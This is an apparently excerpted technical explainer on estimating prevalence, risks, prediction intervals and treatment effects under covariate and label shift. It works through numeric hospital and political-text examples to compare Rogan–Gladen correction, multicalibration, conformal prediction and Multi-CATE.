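The *prevalence* of a category is the share of a population that falls into it, such as the proportion of people with a disease or the proportion of political texts that attack an opponent. Prevalence is the average of a 0/1 outcome, so estimating it in a new population is the same problem as estimating a death rate. A large language model (LLM) can follow written instructions to label thousands of texts cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so researchers ask people to label a smaller sample and use those labels to correct the LLM's count.

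The simplest estimate, *classify and count*, is the share of texts that the classifier puts in the category, with no correction. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used it to estimate how many of the summaries submitted by online workers were written by an LLM, counting every summary with a predicted probability above 0.5. The estimate is correct only if there are as many false positives as false negatives.

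A second method corrects for known error rates. Let π be the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity (the share of true cases that the classifier flags) and Sp the specificity (the share of other records that it leaves unflagged). The share of records it flags is then

F = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp),

and solving for π gives

π = (F − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) applies the idea to LLMs, using a human-validated sample to measure the error rates. The division magnifies noise when the classifier is weak. If Se and Sp are both 0.6, an error of one percentage point in F becomes an error of five points in π.

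Researchers can also calibrate the classifier and then average its probabilities, which is the imputation estimate with a model calibrated in the ordinary sense. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) tested this on a simulated dataset of 20,000 items with a true prevalence of 20%. A strong classifier gave an estimate of 39.68% without calibration and 20.40% after calibration on up to 2,000 labelled items, 200 from each tenth of the score range. Calibration changed a weak classifier's estimate from 35.36% to 19.71%.

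Those figures are for the population that supplied the calibration sample. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* requires an assumption about what stays the same in another population. If the relation between scores and outcomes is stable, the calibrated probabilities still hold. If instead the score distributions among true cases and among non-cases are each stable, the analyst should estimate the proportions in which the two distributions are mixed in the new population. The Rogan–Gladen formula does this for a yes/no flag.

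The second assumption fits *label shift*, which *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes as a change in how common each class is, while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In an epidemic, for example, more people are ill, but the ill have the same symptoms as before. Label shift and covariate shift need different corrections, and using the wrong one can give worse results than making no correction.

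Suppose an LLM has to find attacks on political opponents in news reports and campaign posts. Attacks in campaign posts are blunt, so it catches most of them, but it also flags many harmless posts:

| | News reports | Campaign posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 30% | 70% |
| Texts that are attacks | 10% | 60% |
| Attacks that the LLM flags | 50% | 90% |
| Other texts that the LLM flags | 5% | 20% |

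In the source, the LLM has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 93.5%. It flags 20% of texts, which happens to equal the true prevalence. In the target, it flags 46.25%, and the true prevalence is 45%. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the source's error rates gives (0.4625 − 0.065) / 0.675, or 58.9%. The correction increases the error from about one percentage point to 14, because it uses the source's rate of 6.5% for harmless texts flagged, and the target's rate is 12.6%. Sensitivity is also different in the target, at 87.3%.

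Ordinary calibration errs in the other direction. In the source, 74% of flagged texts and 6.5% of unflagged texts are attacks. In the target, 46.25% of texts are flagged, so applying these probabilities gives 0.4625 × 0.74 + 0.5375 × 0.065, or 37.7%. A flag is more reliable on a campaign post than on a news report, and the target has many more flagged campaign posts, but a single calibration curve does not account for this.

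Multicalibration with genre as the subgroup means calibrating separately in each genre. In news reports, the probabilities are then 53% for flagged texts and 6% for unflagged ones. In campaign posts, they are 87% and 16%. Before rounding, these probabilities average exactly 45% over the target.

For comparison, suppose that attacks become more common through label shift, so that 45% of texts are attacks, but attacks and harmless texts each keep their source mix of genres. The same four methods then give:

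| Estimate | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 58.9% | 45.0% |
| One calibration curve | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| Calibration within each genre | 45.0% | 32.4% |
| True prevalence | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Under label shift, only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer. The proportion of attacks has risen within each genre, from 10% to about 27% among news reports, so probabilities learned from the source population no longer apply. A researcher has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which kind of shift is more plausible.

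Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, make this argument for covariate shift in general. They show that the error rates used by standard corrections can change between populations, and prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate under such a shift. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while that of the multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Bias also changes with the size of the shift in the political-text example. For every ten percentage points by which the share of campaign posts exceeds that in the source, the bias changes by +2.8 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimate and −1.5 points for the single calibration curve.

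Estimating an average requires less than multicalibration under the theorem. If only the mix of genres changes, a model without an LLM that predicts 10% for every news report and 60% for every campaign post also gives 45%. The LLM helps when the texts within a genre also differ between source and target. For example, a target may contain more posts written just before an election, and the LLM can detect their sharper tone even if nobody recorded the date.

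Linder and colleagues tested their method on two sets of real data. They estimated the share of people employed in different US states, using the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. They also used an LLM to classify political texts from four countries. Multicalibration substantially reduced the bias in both cases. One would expect some bias to remain, because the correction can't account for differences between populations that the inputs don't capture. For example, two people with the same age and education may have different chances of a job in different states, and politicians in different countries may express the same position differently.

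Linder and colleagues caution that the calibration data should cover the main features on which target populations may differ. In the example, a researcher who didn't record the genre would have to use a single calibration curve, which gives an estimate of 37.7%. Two of the colleagues, Tax and Haimovich, also developed MCGrad, so this is further evidence from people who build such tools, not an independent check.

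Evidence from a large online platform is more mixed on how often the extra work matters. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much of what users see belongs to a given category. It sorts content into buckets by a model's score and uses LLM labels to measure the category's prevalence in each bucket once, for the whole platform. For any segment of users or content, it then averages these bucket figures, weighted by how often the segment's content falls into each bucket. The bucket figures form a single calibration curve, which worked well for countries. Over 30 days in the six countries with the most engagement, the estimates were at about the same level as separate LLM-based estimates for each country and fluctuated less from day to day.

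It works less well for content on different subjects. At the same model score, AI-generated content may be more common among art than among home décor, in which case the platform-wide curve gives wrong estimates for both. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* suggests testing whether the prevalence within buckets differs between segments, correcting for the number of tests. This is a multicalibration audit with segments as the subgroups. Where it finds no difference, one curve is enough, and separate calibration would only add noise.

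### Uncertainty, and who picks the target

An estimated death rate or prevalence is of limited use without an uncertainty interval, and the theorem doesn't provide one. The obvious way to compute one treats the model's predictions as observed data, which can make the interval far too narrow.

Suppose the source hospital learned its rates of 0.10 and 0.60 from 1,000 patients, and the target hospital has 1,000 unlabelled records. The predictions for those records average 0.45, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. But the source hospital learned the rate for old patients from only 200 people, and the uncertainty in the two learned rates adds a standard error of 2.4 points. A 95% interval should therefore be about ±5 points, rather than the ±1.4 points calculated from the predictions alone. With a million target records, the interval from the predictions alone would shrink to ±0.05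 points, but the true uncertainty would still be almost ±5 points. The human-labelled sample also limits the precision when an LLM labels texts, which is easy to overlook because the LLM can label so many.

Collecting a few outcomes in the target is one way to deal with any remaining bias. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) simulates a Census Bureau statistician who wants to know the average income in Alabama, Oregon, Massachusetts or Texas and has an income model trained on Californians. The statistician uses the model to help choose which people in the new state to ask for their income. The 90% intervals contained the true average in more than 89% of runs in every state, and they were 15% to 16% narrower than intervals from a simple random sample. The model was most biased for Alabama and Oregon, but the intervals were still valid there because the new outcomes correct the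 model's errors. However, somebody has to collect outcomes in each target, and avoiding that is the main attraction of target-independent learning.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a similar benchmark for LLM labels. An LLM guesses Californians' incomes from their survey profiles, and the researchers compare its guesses with the real answers on whether each income is above $50,000. They leave out the survey weights, so the results describe the people in the sample, not the population of California. This distinction matters for a method meant to carry averages from one population to another. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, weighted their mortality target.

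In all these tests, the people who chose the method also chose the target. Kim and colleagues designed the voting shifts themselves, and both mortality surveys come from the same country and nearly the same years. Linder and colleagues had less control over their targets because they used US states, whose borders already existed, but they still chose the outcome and the inputs. In a stricter test, one team would publish a model, its audit class and its tolerance, and a second team would then pick a population with known outcomes that the first team had never considered.

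## Individual predictions and prediction intervals on unseen targets

A model can predict a hospital's death rate correctly but be wrong about every patient's risk, which makes it useless to a doctor deciding how to treat one patient. For example, a model that predicts 0.45 for everyone in the first target has the correct average, but its predictions are 0.35 too high for the young and 0.15 too low for the old.

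If a model were calibrated on the target, a prediction of 0.20 would at least mean that 20% of the target records with that prediction have the outcome. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the outcome rate at each prediction stays the same under covariate shift exactly when the average true probability among records with that prediction is equal in source and target. The model that predicts 0.20 for everyone fails this condition because the two populations have different outcome rates.

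The record-number model, which predicts 0 or 0.20 for the young depending on their record number, meets the condition. All patients with a prediction of 0 are young, and 10% of them have the outcome in both populations. But meeting the condition means only that the model is as badly calibrated on the target as on the source. Dong and colleagues use their condition to train a model for one target using its unlabelled records, so their method can't be used to prepare a model for unknown targets. A source hospital can instead audit a model against every candidate density ratio, separately at each level of the prediction. A model that passes is approximately calibrated on all the targets in the class.

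Even that isn't enough, because a calibrated model may still give everyone the same prediction. Write μ(x) for E[Y | x], the true probability. A stricter measure is the mean squared distance from it on the target,

E_t[(μ(X) − f(X))²].

On the first target, this is 0.0525 for the model that predicts 0.45 for everyone, 0.003 for the record-number model and zero for the perfect model.

### A re-weighting that depends on the prediction

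Deng and colleagues show how to control this distance without seeing the target. Among patients with the same x, the outcome Y averages μ(x), so one of the two factors in the square can be replaced:

E_t[(μ(X) − f(X))²] = E_t[(μ(X) − f(X)) · (Y − f(X))].

Moving to the source with the density ratio gives

E_s[w(X) · (μ(X) − f(X)) · (Y − f(X))].

This is again a weighted average of the source errors, but the weight is now w(x) · (μ(x) − f(x)), which depends on the prediction as well as on x. The analyst knows neither w nor μ. She therefore chooses a class C of candidate density ratios, as before, and a class P of candidate regression functions p(x), and requires that

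|E_s[c(X) · (p(X) − f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α for every c in C and every p in P.

If C contains the first target's density ratio and P contains the perfect model, the record-number model has a weighted error of 0.003 and fails at any smaller tolerance. The tolerance now limits a squared distance, so it has to be small. Even α = 0.01 permits a typical error of 0.1. The distance is also an average over patients, so a model can meet the requirement and still be badly wrong about a few of them.

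Real classes contain neither w nor μ exactly. Theorem 11 of Deng and colleagues measures the two approximation errors by

β₁(p) = √E_s[(p(X) − μ(X))⁴] and β₂(c) = √E_s[(c(X) − w(X))⁴].

If no candidate weight exceeds W, their bound becomes

E_t[(μ(X) − f(X))²] ≤ α + √(8W² · β₁(p) + 2β₂(c)),

for whichever c and p make it smallest. The correction loop described earlier produces such a model. The number of corrections grows as W² / α², although the printed theorem has W where the general result requires its square.

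### Does this assume a good model to begin with?

The bound is small only if P already contains a function close to μ. If it does, fitting P by ordinary least squares to enough source data would also find a function close to μ. Under covariate shift, that function is also the right one for the target, so it is unclear what the audit adds.

The printed bound is a weak defence of the method. Suppose C contains the first target's density ratio, so that W = 3.5 and β₂ is zero, and the best candidate p is off by 0.05 for every patient. Then p has a mean squared distance of 0.0025 on the target. The theorem guarantees only that the corrected model's mean squared distance is at most α + 0.495, whereas predicting ½ for everyone guarantees at most 0.25.

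But the requirement is much stronger than the bound suggests. By simple algebra,

2(p − f)(μ − f) = (f − μ)² − (p − μ)² + (f − p)².

Averaging this over a target whose density ratio is in C, and using the requirement on the left-hand side, gives

E_t[(f − μ)²] ≤ E_t[(p − μ)²] − E_t[(f − p)²] + 2α for every p in P.

In the example, the guarantee is now 0.0025 + 2α. If the true density ratio isn't in C, the proof from the universal adaptability theorem adds 2Δ(c), twice the misspecification error.

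This inequality doesn't assume that any candidate is good. It bounds the model's squared error by that of the best candidate for each target, plus 2α, even if different candidates are best for different targets. Suppose P contains two published models:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True rates | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Model A predicts perfectly on a target with only young patients, and model B does so on one with only old patients. If C contains the density ratios of both these targets, a model that passes the audit with α = 0.0001 must be within 0.01 of the truth for each age group. Neither published model is this accurate for both groups, and least squares restricted to these two would pick A, whose predictions are 0.20 too low for old patients. The audit is therefore worth the extra work when no single candidate is accurate everywhere. It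 requires a larger search because it must pair every density ratio with every regression function, and the resulting weights all change whenever f does.

Deng and colleagues apply the same idea to missing data by treating the complete records as the source and all records as the target. They state a theorem that bounds E[(Y − f(X))²] by α plus an approximation error. This can't be right, because even a perfect model has a positive squared error when outcomes are random (0.12 in the two-group source). The argument works for the distance from μ if the weights are the ratio of all records to complete ones (the paper prints the inverse) and if, given all the inputs, whether a record is complete doesn't depend on the outcome.

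### Intervals instead of single numbers

For a numerical outcome, such as the length of a hospital stay, a doctor may want a range that contains the true value with 90% probability. *Coverage* is the share of patients whose outcome falls inside their range.

Suppose a model h predicts the length of stay, and its absolute error, R = |Y − h(X)|, is spread evenly between 0 and 4 days for young patients and between 0 and 10 days for old ones. The interval h(x) ± 5 days covers every young patient and half of the old ones. Its coverage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 on the source, as intended, but only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on the first target.

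To catch this in advance, Deng and colleagues replace the prediction error by the coverage error. Let q(x) be the half-width of the interval for patients with inputs x, and let 1{R ≤ q(X)} be 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if not. The requirement is

|E_s[c(X) · (1{R ≤ q(X)} − 0.9)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

When c is the first target's density ratio, the ±5-day interval gives 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.4 = −0.25, which equals the shortfall on that target.

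The guarantee, their Theorem 12, follows the proof for averages. The coverage gap on the target equals

E_s[w(X) · (1{R ≤ q(X)} − 0.9)].

Adding and subtracting a candidate c splits this into a part that the audit limits to α and a part with the weight w(X) − c(X). The coverage error is never larger than 1 in absolute value, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the second part is at most β = √E_s[(w(X) − c(X))²]. The coverage on the target therefore differs from 90% by at most

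α + β.

If C contains only the first target's density ratio, then for the hospital where 65% of patients are old, β = √(0.8 × 0.0625² + 0.2 × 0.25²) = 0.125. With α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees at least 76.5% coverage there. One set of intervals that passes the audit starts at ±5 days and adds an amount proportional to the density ratio, giving ±5.4 days for the young and ±8.6 for the old. These intervals cover all of the young and 85.7% of the old, so overall coverage is 90% on the first target and 90.7% at this hospital.

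If the coverage on the source is also 90%, the coverage error is 0.1 for nine patients in ten and −0.9 for the tenth. Its root mean square is then 0.3, so the bound becomes α + 0.3β and the guaranteed coverage rises to about 85%. For this hospital, which is a mixture of the source and the first target, auditing both density ratios guarantees 89% coverage.

Prediction intervals need a stronger covariate shift assumption than averages do. If old patients stay equally long on average in both hospitals but their stays vary more in the target, the intervals will be too short. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is continuous and that its density has an upper limit, so that a small change in the interval can't add or remove many patients. An analyst who programs the method should take the sign of the coverage error from the paper's Theorem 4, because Theorem 12 has the opposite sign, which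 would make the corrections move the limits the wrong way.

Correct coverage doesn't make an interval useful. A procedure that ignores the patient and returns the whole number line nine times in ten, and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 90% coverage under every weighting. *Multivalidity* excludes such procedures by requiring 90% coverage among patients with the same interval limit, much as multicalibration does for predictions. But Deng and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this exactly for every distribution in finite samples unless it rounds the limits or makes some intervals infinitely long. They also show that, under regularity conditions, correcting the starting limits increases their mean squared distance from the ideal limits on the source by at most a constant factor, so good limits stay fairly close to ideal.

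### What a finite sample can guarantee

The bound α + β assumes exact averages over the source population. Deng and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, but they don't specify its constants, so a hospital with 1,000 patients can't use it to calculate what coverage to expect.

In the simplest form of *conformal prediction*, the hospital sets aside 99 patients it didn't use for training, computes the model's absolute error for each, and uses the 90th smallest error as the half-width of every new patient's interval. If a new patient comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval covers her outcome with a probability of at least 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution.

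The argument fails when the inputs shift, because the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the others. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) correct for the shift by weighting each of the 99 errors by its density ratio. The new patient also gets a weight, which is attached to an error of unknown, possibly infinite, size. For the first target, the weighted method gives about ±8.6 days for everybody in large samples, and for the hospital with 40% old patients it gives ±7.5 days.

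With the exact density ratio, coverage is again at least 90% in samples of any size, provided there is overlap. But if the 99 weights add up to 99, a new patient with a weight above 11 accounts for more than 10% of the total, and her interval is infinite. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage depends on knowing the density ratio exactly or approximating it well. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio from unlabelled target records and still found correct coverage in a low-dimensional example. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) allows for uncertainty in the estimated weights. All of these methods require some information about the particular target.

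Two other methods protect against a whole class of shifts. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) fits the interval's half-width by *quantile regression*, which estimates a chosen percentile of the errors instead of their mean. The regression has one column for each subgroup. It makes the coverage errors average to zero over every column, as least squares does for the errors themselves, apart from a small discrepancy due to the few records it fits exactly.

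In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) include the new patient in the regression. Since her outcome is unknown, they try each possible value and keep those whose error is no larger than the fitted half-width. The coverage errors now average out over all the patients, including the new one, who is exchangeable with the rest. So for every non-negative weight function that is a linear combination of the columns, coverage on the corresponding target is at least 90% at any sample size.

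For continuous errors, Gibbs and colleagues also limit how far coverage can exceed 90%. If the two columns are a constant and the first target's density ratio, and the hospital has 1,000 calibration patients, coverage on that target exceeds 90% by at most 2 × 3.5 / 1,001, or 0.7 percentage points. A randomised version of the method removes this excess.

| Method | Shifts covered | Guarantee for a 90% interval | Needed at the time of use |
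|---|---|---|---|
| Tibshirani and colleagues | One, with a known density ratio | At least 90%, averaged over calibration samples | Density ratio and calibration errors |
| Jung and colleagues | Each listed subgroup | Close to 90% with high probability over the calibration sample | Fitted half-widths |
| Gibbs and colleagues | All non-negative combinations of the columns | At least 90%, averaged over calibration samples | Calibration errors |
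| Deng and colleagues | All shifts near a class of density ratios | Within α + β of 90%, if the audits are accurate | Fitted half-widths |

The coverage guarantee averages over calibration samples, which is a weakness for a hospital that calibrates once and publishes the result. With 99 calibration patients, the simple method's coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across calibration samples, even without shift. An unlucky hospital may publish intervals with 84% coverage, and everyone who uses them is affected. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies guarantees that hold for the sample at hand.

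The guarantee of Jung and colleagues is of this kind, but its margin is wide. As Gibbs and colleagues state it, the margin shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many patients. With 10,000 calibration patients and ten subgroups, the formula gives a margin of almost 100 percentage points for a subgroup containing 10% of patients, before applying an unspecified constant. For the same subgroup, the method of Gibbs and colleagues has an average coverage between 90% and 91%. In their simulations, the coverage of plain quantile regression fell notably short of 90% when there was one column for every 10 or 20 calibration records. The coverage of their own method stayed close to 90% from sample to sample, although their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

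However, their method must refit the regression for each new patient, so the source hospital has to share its calibration errors or run the computation for others, as with propensity weighting. The methods of Jung and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues produce a fixed function that the hospital can publish.

The exponential weights from logistic propensity scores can't be expressed with a short list of columns. For richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the regression, because with as many columns as patients every interval would be infinite. Exact coverage is then impossible, but they can estimate the coverage under any particular shift in the class. A hospital could publish these estimates with the intervals. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on unlabelled data, objects that an analyst rarely knows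 the right class in advance and that the intervals can be too wide to be useful. The first objection applies to all target-independent learning. The second is usually more serious for larger classes, because protection against more shifts usually requires wider intervals.

### One predictor for many losses

Users also differ in how much each kind of mistake matters to them. Suppose an unnecessary treatment does one unit of harm and a missed case does six. Treating a patient is then worthwhile if her risk is above 1/7. Young patients have a true risk of 10%, so they should go untreated, with an average harm of 6 × 0.10 = 0.60. The record-number model assigns half of them a risk of 0.20. Treating that half does an average harm of 0.90 per patient, which raises the average over all young patients to 0.75. A different ratio of harms would move the threshold and might make the same prediction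 errors harmless.

An *omnipredictor* is a model whose predictions serve many such loss functions. Each user treats the predicted probability as true and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The result must be nearly as good as the best rule in a comparison class H, even one trained specially for that loss. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, extend this to many populations. For every loss in a very broad class and every subgroup g in a chosen collection, the average loss within g must be at most

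(the lowest average loss of any rule in H within g) + ε / √P_s(g),

where P_s(g) is the subgroup's share of the source. For a subgroup that makes up 1% of the source, the allowance is 10ε.

The condition used here is *step calibration*. A patient's prediction error counts only if the prediction is at most v and a rule h in H gives the patient a value of at most u; otherwise it is set to zero. The average of these errors over each subgroup must be nearly zero for every choice of v, u and h. This is easier to learn than full multicalibration, which constrains the errors at each level of the prediction separately.

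Like the earlier argument about the medical board, the proof uses outcomes simulated from the model's probabilities. Acting on those probabilities is optimal for the simulated outcomes by definition. Step calibration ensures that replacing simulated outcomes with real ones hardly changes the average loss, either for the user's actions or for any rule in H. The user's actions therefore do nearly as well on real outcomes as any of those rules.

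The main result concerns the number of labelled records. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

(d_H + d_G) / ε³,

where d_H and d_G measure the richness of the comparison class and of the collection of subgroups. The number of loss functions doesn't appear, and there may be infinitely many. The best earlier result for omniprediction required 1 / ε⁴. If the predictor may be random, 1 / ε² is enough, which is the same rate as for a single loss on a single population. With d_H + d_G = 50 and ε = 0.05, this is 400,000 records for a fixed predictor and 20,000 for a random one, ignoring constants and logarithms. A random predictor draws one of many models whenever someone uses it, so the same patient could get two different risk estimates on the same day.

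Balakrishnan and colleagues state their result for subgroups of the source, but it extends to general re-weightings because any target is a mixture of subgroups of the form "patients whose density ratio is at least t". The first target, for example, is a mixture of 37.5% source population and 62.5% old patients, so its allowance is 0.375ε + 0.625ε / √0.2, or 1.77ε. In general, if the density ratio never exceeds W, the allowance is at most ε√W.

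For a logistic propensity score, each of these subgroups contains the patients for whom a weighted sum of the inputs is above some cutoff. With forty inputs there are infinitely many such subgroups, but their richness d_G is only 41, so covering every logistic shift with bounded weights takes a modest number of records.

Training the fixed predictor is much harder computationally, because an algorithm must repeatedly find the subgroup, rule and cutoffs with the largest remaining error. This search is at least as hard as the audits discussed earlier. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume an oracle that performs it, and leave open how many records a computationally efficient method would need.

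## Treatment effects and survival times

The audits described so far compare predictions with recorded outcomes. To judge whether a drug will help a patient, a doctor needs to predict the difference the drug makes, which nobody can record. Survival studies also can't record some survival times, because some patients leave early or are still alive when the study ends.

Multiaccuracy allows a substitute, because it involves only weighted averages. Let Y* be a number computed from the data whose average, given x, is the quantity we want to predict. For any weights,

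E_s[c(X) · (Y* − f(X))] = E_s[c(X) · (E[Y* | X] − f(X))].

An analyst can therefore audit against Y* even if it is far from the truth for each patient, although a noisier Y* requires more records. Getting the average right is harder because it requires an assumption about why the data are missing, which covariate shift doesn't provide.

### Two potential outcomes, one record

Write Y(1) for what would happen to a patient with the drug and Y(0) for what would happen without it. The *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE, is

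τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so her record contains one of the two outcomes and never the difference.

Suppose the death rates of 10% for the young and 60% for the old are those without the drug, and the drug lowers them to 8% and 40%. Its effect on the death rate is then −0.02 for the young and −0.20 for the old, which averages −0.056 at the source and −0.146 in the first target. Doctors at the source give the drug to 25% of young and 75% of old patients, so 21.7% of treated patients die, compared with 13.8% of untreated ones. The drug appears to raise the death rate, even though it lowers it in both groups, because treated patients are older on average. Statisticians call this *confounding*.

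Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, treat confounding as one more covariate shift. The treated and the untreated are two source populations, and neither has the make-up of the target. The simplest form of their method, Multi-CATE, has four steps:

1. Split the source data into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a regression f₁ to the treated patients and another, f₀, to the untreated.
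3. On the second part, audit and correct f₁ with treated patients only, and f₀ with untreated patients only.
4. Predict the effect as f₁(x) − f₀(x).

The first two steps and the subtraction are a standard method called the *T-learner*. The correction in step 3 is the loop described earlier.

Let a(x) be the probability that a source patient with inputs x gets the drug. To turn the treated patients into the target, the audit needs the weight

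w₁(x) = w(x) · P(treated) / a(x),

and the untreated need the same formula with P(untreated) and 1 − a(x). (The paper's printed version has the treated population's density ratio on both sides, where the right-hand side should have w.)

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, target to source | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Weight for treated patients | 0.525 | 1.63 |
| Weight for untreated patients | 0.325 | 9.1 |

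The last weight is large because few old patients go without the drug. The 1,000 source patients include only 50 untreated old patients, so the estimate of their death rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The overlap condition is now stricter, since every kind of patient in the target must occur among both the treated and the untreated source patients.

If each regression passes its audit with tolerance α, the estimated average effect on the target is off by at most 2α, because the two errors can add up. Kern and colleagues prove the same bound for subgroups of the target if the audit class contains the products of subgroup functions and weights, which is the same condition as for ordinary predictions.

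An alternative approach trains the model to minimise its worst loss over a class of populations. Kern and colleagues point out that such a model may not converge to the true effect even with unlimited data, because its predictions are more cautious where outcomes are noisy. The true effect, by contrast, always passes a multiaccuracy audit.

### A pseudo-outcome for the effect

The analyst can also audit the predicted effect directly. The *DR-learner* (DR stands for doubly robust) replaces the missing difference with

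Y* = f₁(x) − f₀(x) + (Y − f₁(x)) / a(x) for a treated patient, and

Y* = f₁(x) − f₀(x) − (Y − f₀(x)) / (1 − a(x)) for an untreated one.

For old patients, with correct regressions and a(x) = 0.75, this gives 0.60 for a treated patient who dies and −0.73 for one who survives. Untreated patients get −1.8 if they die and 2.2 if they survive. None of these values is a sensible estimate of an individual patient's effect, but their average over old patients is the correct −0.20. The average is still −0.20 if both regressions wrongly predict 0.50 for everyone. The substitute has the right average if either the regressions or the treatment probabilities are right.

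Kern and colleagues use four separate samples for this version. They estimate a(x) on the first and the two regressions on the second, fit a model of Y* on the third, and audit that model on the fourth. The audit then needs only the ordinary density ratio, 3.5 for the old, because Y* already includes the division by 1 − a(x). They also prove that if the T-learner's audit class includes the inverse treatment probabilities as extra factors, the T-learner's result passes the DR-learner's audit to within 2α.

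### When doctors know more than the record

Both versions assume *no unmeasured confounding*, which is Rosenbaum and Rubin's condition that treatment is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given the recorded inputs.

Suppose half of the old patients are frail, and nobody recorded this. The drug lowers the death rate from 80% to 60% among the frail and from 40% to 20% among the other old patients, so the effect is still −0.20 for both. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the frail and 60% of the others, which is again 75% overall. As a result, 44% of treated old patients die and 48% of untreated ones, so the apparent effect is only −0.04.

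A model that predicts 44% and 48% for the old, and predicts correctly for the young, passes every audit on these data because those are the real rates among the recorded patients. However, its average effect for the first target is −0.034 instead of the correct −0.146. This error remains even if covariate shift holds perfectly and the class contains the exact weights.

The frailty example contradicts a corollary stated by Kern and colleagues. The corollary allows hidden confounding if the audit class contains a particular function of x, the average of 1 / a(x, u) over the hidden characteristic u. A class with every function of age group contains this one, yet the model with 44% and 48% passes the audit with a tolerance of zero. The derivation replaces 1 / a(x, u) with its average, which isn't valid when u also affects the outcome.

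### Auditing on a randomised trial

A randomised trial removes this confounding because chance decides who gets the drug, so frail patients are equally common in both arms on average. But trials are usually small. An observational study of ordinary care may have many times as many patients, although the confounding remains.

Multi-CATE combines the two. The analyst fits f₁ and f₀ on the observational study, then audits and corrects them on the trial. In the example, the audit finds that the prediction is 0.04 too high for treated old patients and 0.12 too low for untreated ones, so the predicted effect is 16 percentage points too high. With 200 old patients in each arm, the trial's own estimate of the effect has a standard error of 5 points, so an error of 16 points is easy to detect but an error of 5 is not. Both arms of the trial have the same mix of patients, apart from chance differences,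 so both audits can use the same weight, the density ratio of the target to the trial.

The observational study is meant to supply a stable but biased starting point, and the trial is meant to remove the bias. Whether this works better than starting from nothing is an empirical question. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that existing proofs for the correction loop do not show that it finishes sooner when it starts from a confounded model.

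### Simulations and a hormone study

Kern and colleagues first tested the method without hidden confounding. Each simulated person has ten inputs, and the true effect is 3x₁ + 5x₂, which averages zero in the source with a standard deviation of about 6. As in the voting study, they raised the odds of a shift to a power s, with s ranging from 0 to 2. They fitted the regressions with random forests and audited them with ridge regression on 500 further source records. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted effects on the target, averaged over 25 runs. The "weighted" T-learner was trained on source records weighted for the target. The causal forest is a random forest designed for treatment effects.

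| Training records | s | T-learner | Corrected T-learner | Weighted T-learner | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 14.99 | 23.65 | 15.01 | 12.52 |
| 500 | 1 | 34.82 | 22.51 | 30.83 | 39.10 |
| 500 | 2 | 40.18 | 22.70 | 24.46 | 54.01 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 6.97 | 6.14 | 6.99 | 2.62 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 14.89 | 11.27 | 13.63 | 7.89 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 18.62 | 14.42 | 14.32 | 10.36 |

Correction helped most when training data were scarce and the shift was large. Some of the gain with 500 records may come from the audit sample, which doubled the amount of labelled data. With 5,000 records the extra data hardly matter, and correction still lowered the error at s = 1 by about a quarter. The causal forest did better than the model with or without correction, so a hospital with plenty of data may gain more from choosing a better learner than from correction.

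The correction was also unstable. With 2,000 training records and s = 1, the corrected T-learner's average error was 541, compared with about 14 at the neighbouring shifts. The bias also jumped, and both jumps would be explained by a single run out of 25 in which the predicted effects were about 110 too high. The error of 23.65 in the first row probably has a similar cause, since the error was only 13.76 at the next larger shift.

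Correction improved estimates of the average effect less than the theorem might suggest. At s = 1, it reduced the bias from 4.24 to 3.01 with 500 records and from 2.47 to 1.83 with 5,000. In a second simulation, where the effect depends on all ten inputs, correction with 500 records reduced the bias from 11.09 to 9.26 for the T-learner and from 8.58 to 6.96 for the DR-learner. A causal forest weighted for the target had a bias of 4.95 with 500 records and 0.18 with 5,000. Kern and colleagues set the tolerance at one millionth but stopped the loop after at most five rounds to avoid fitting noise, so the corrected models almost certainly never met the condition that the theorem requires.

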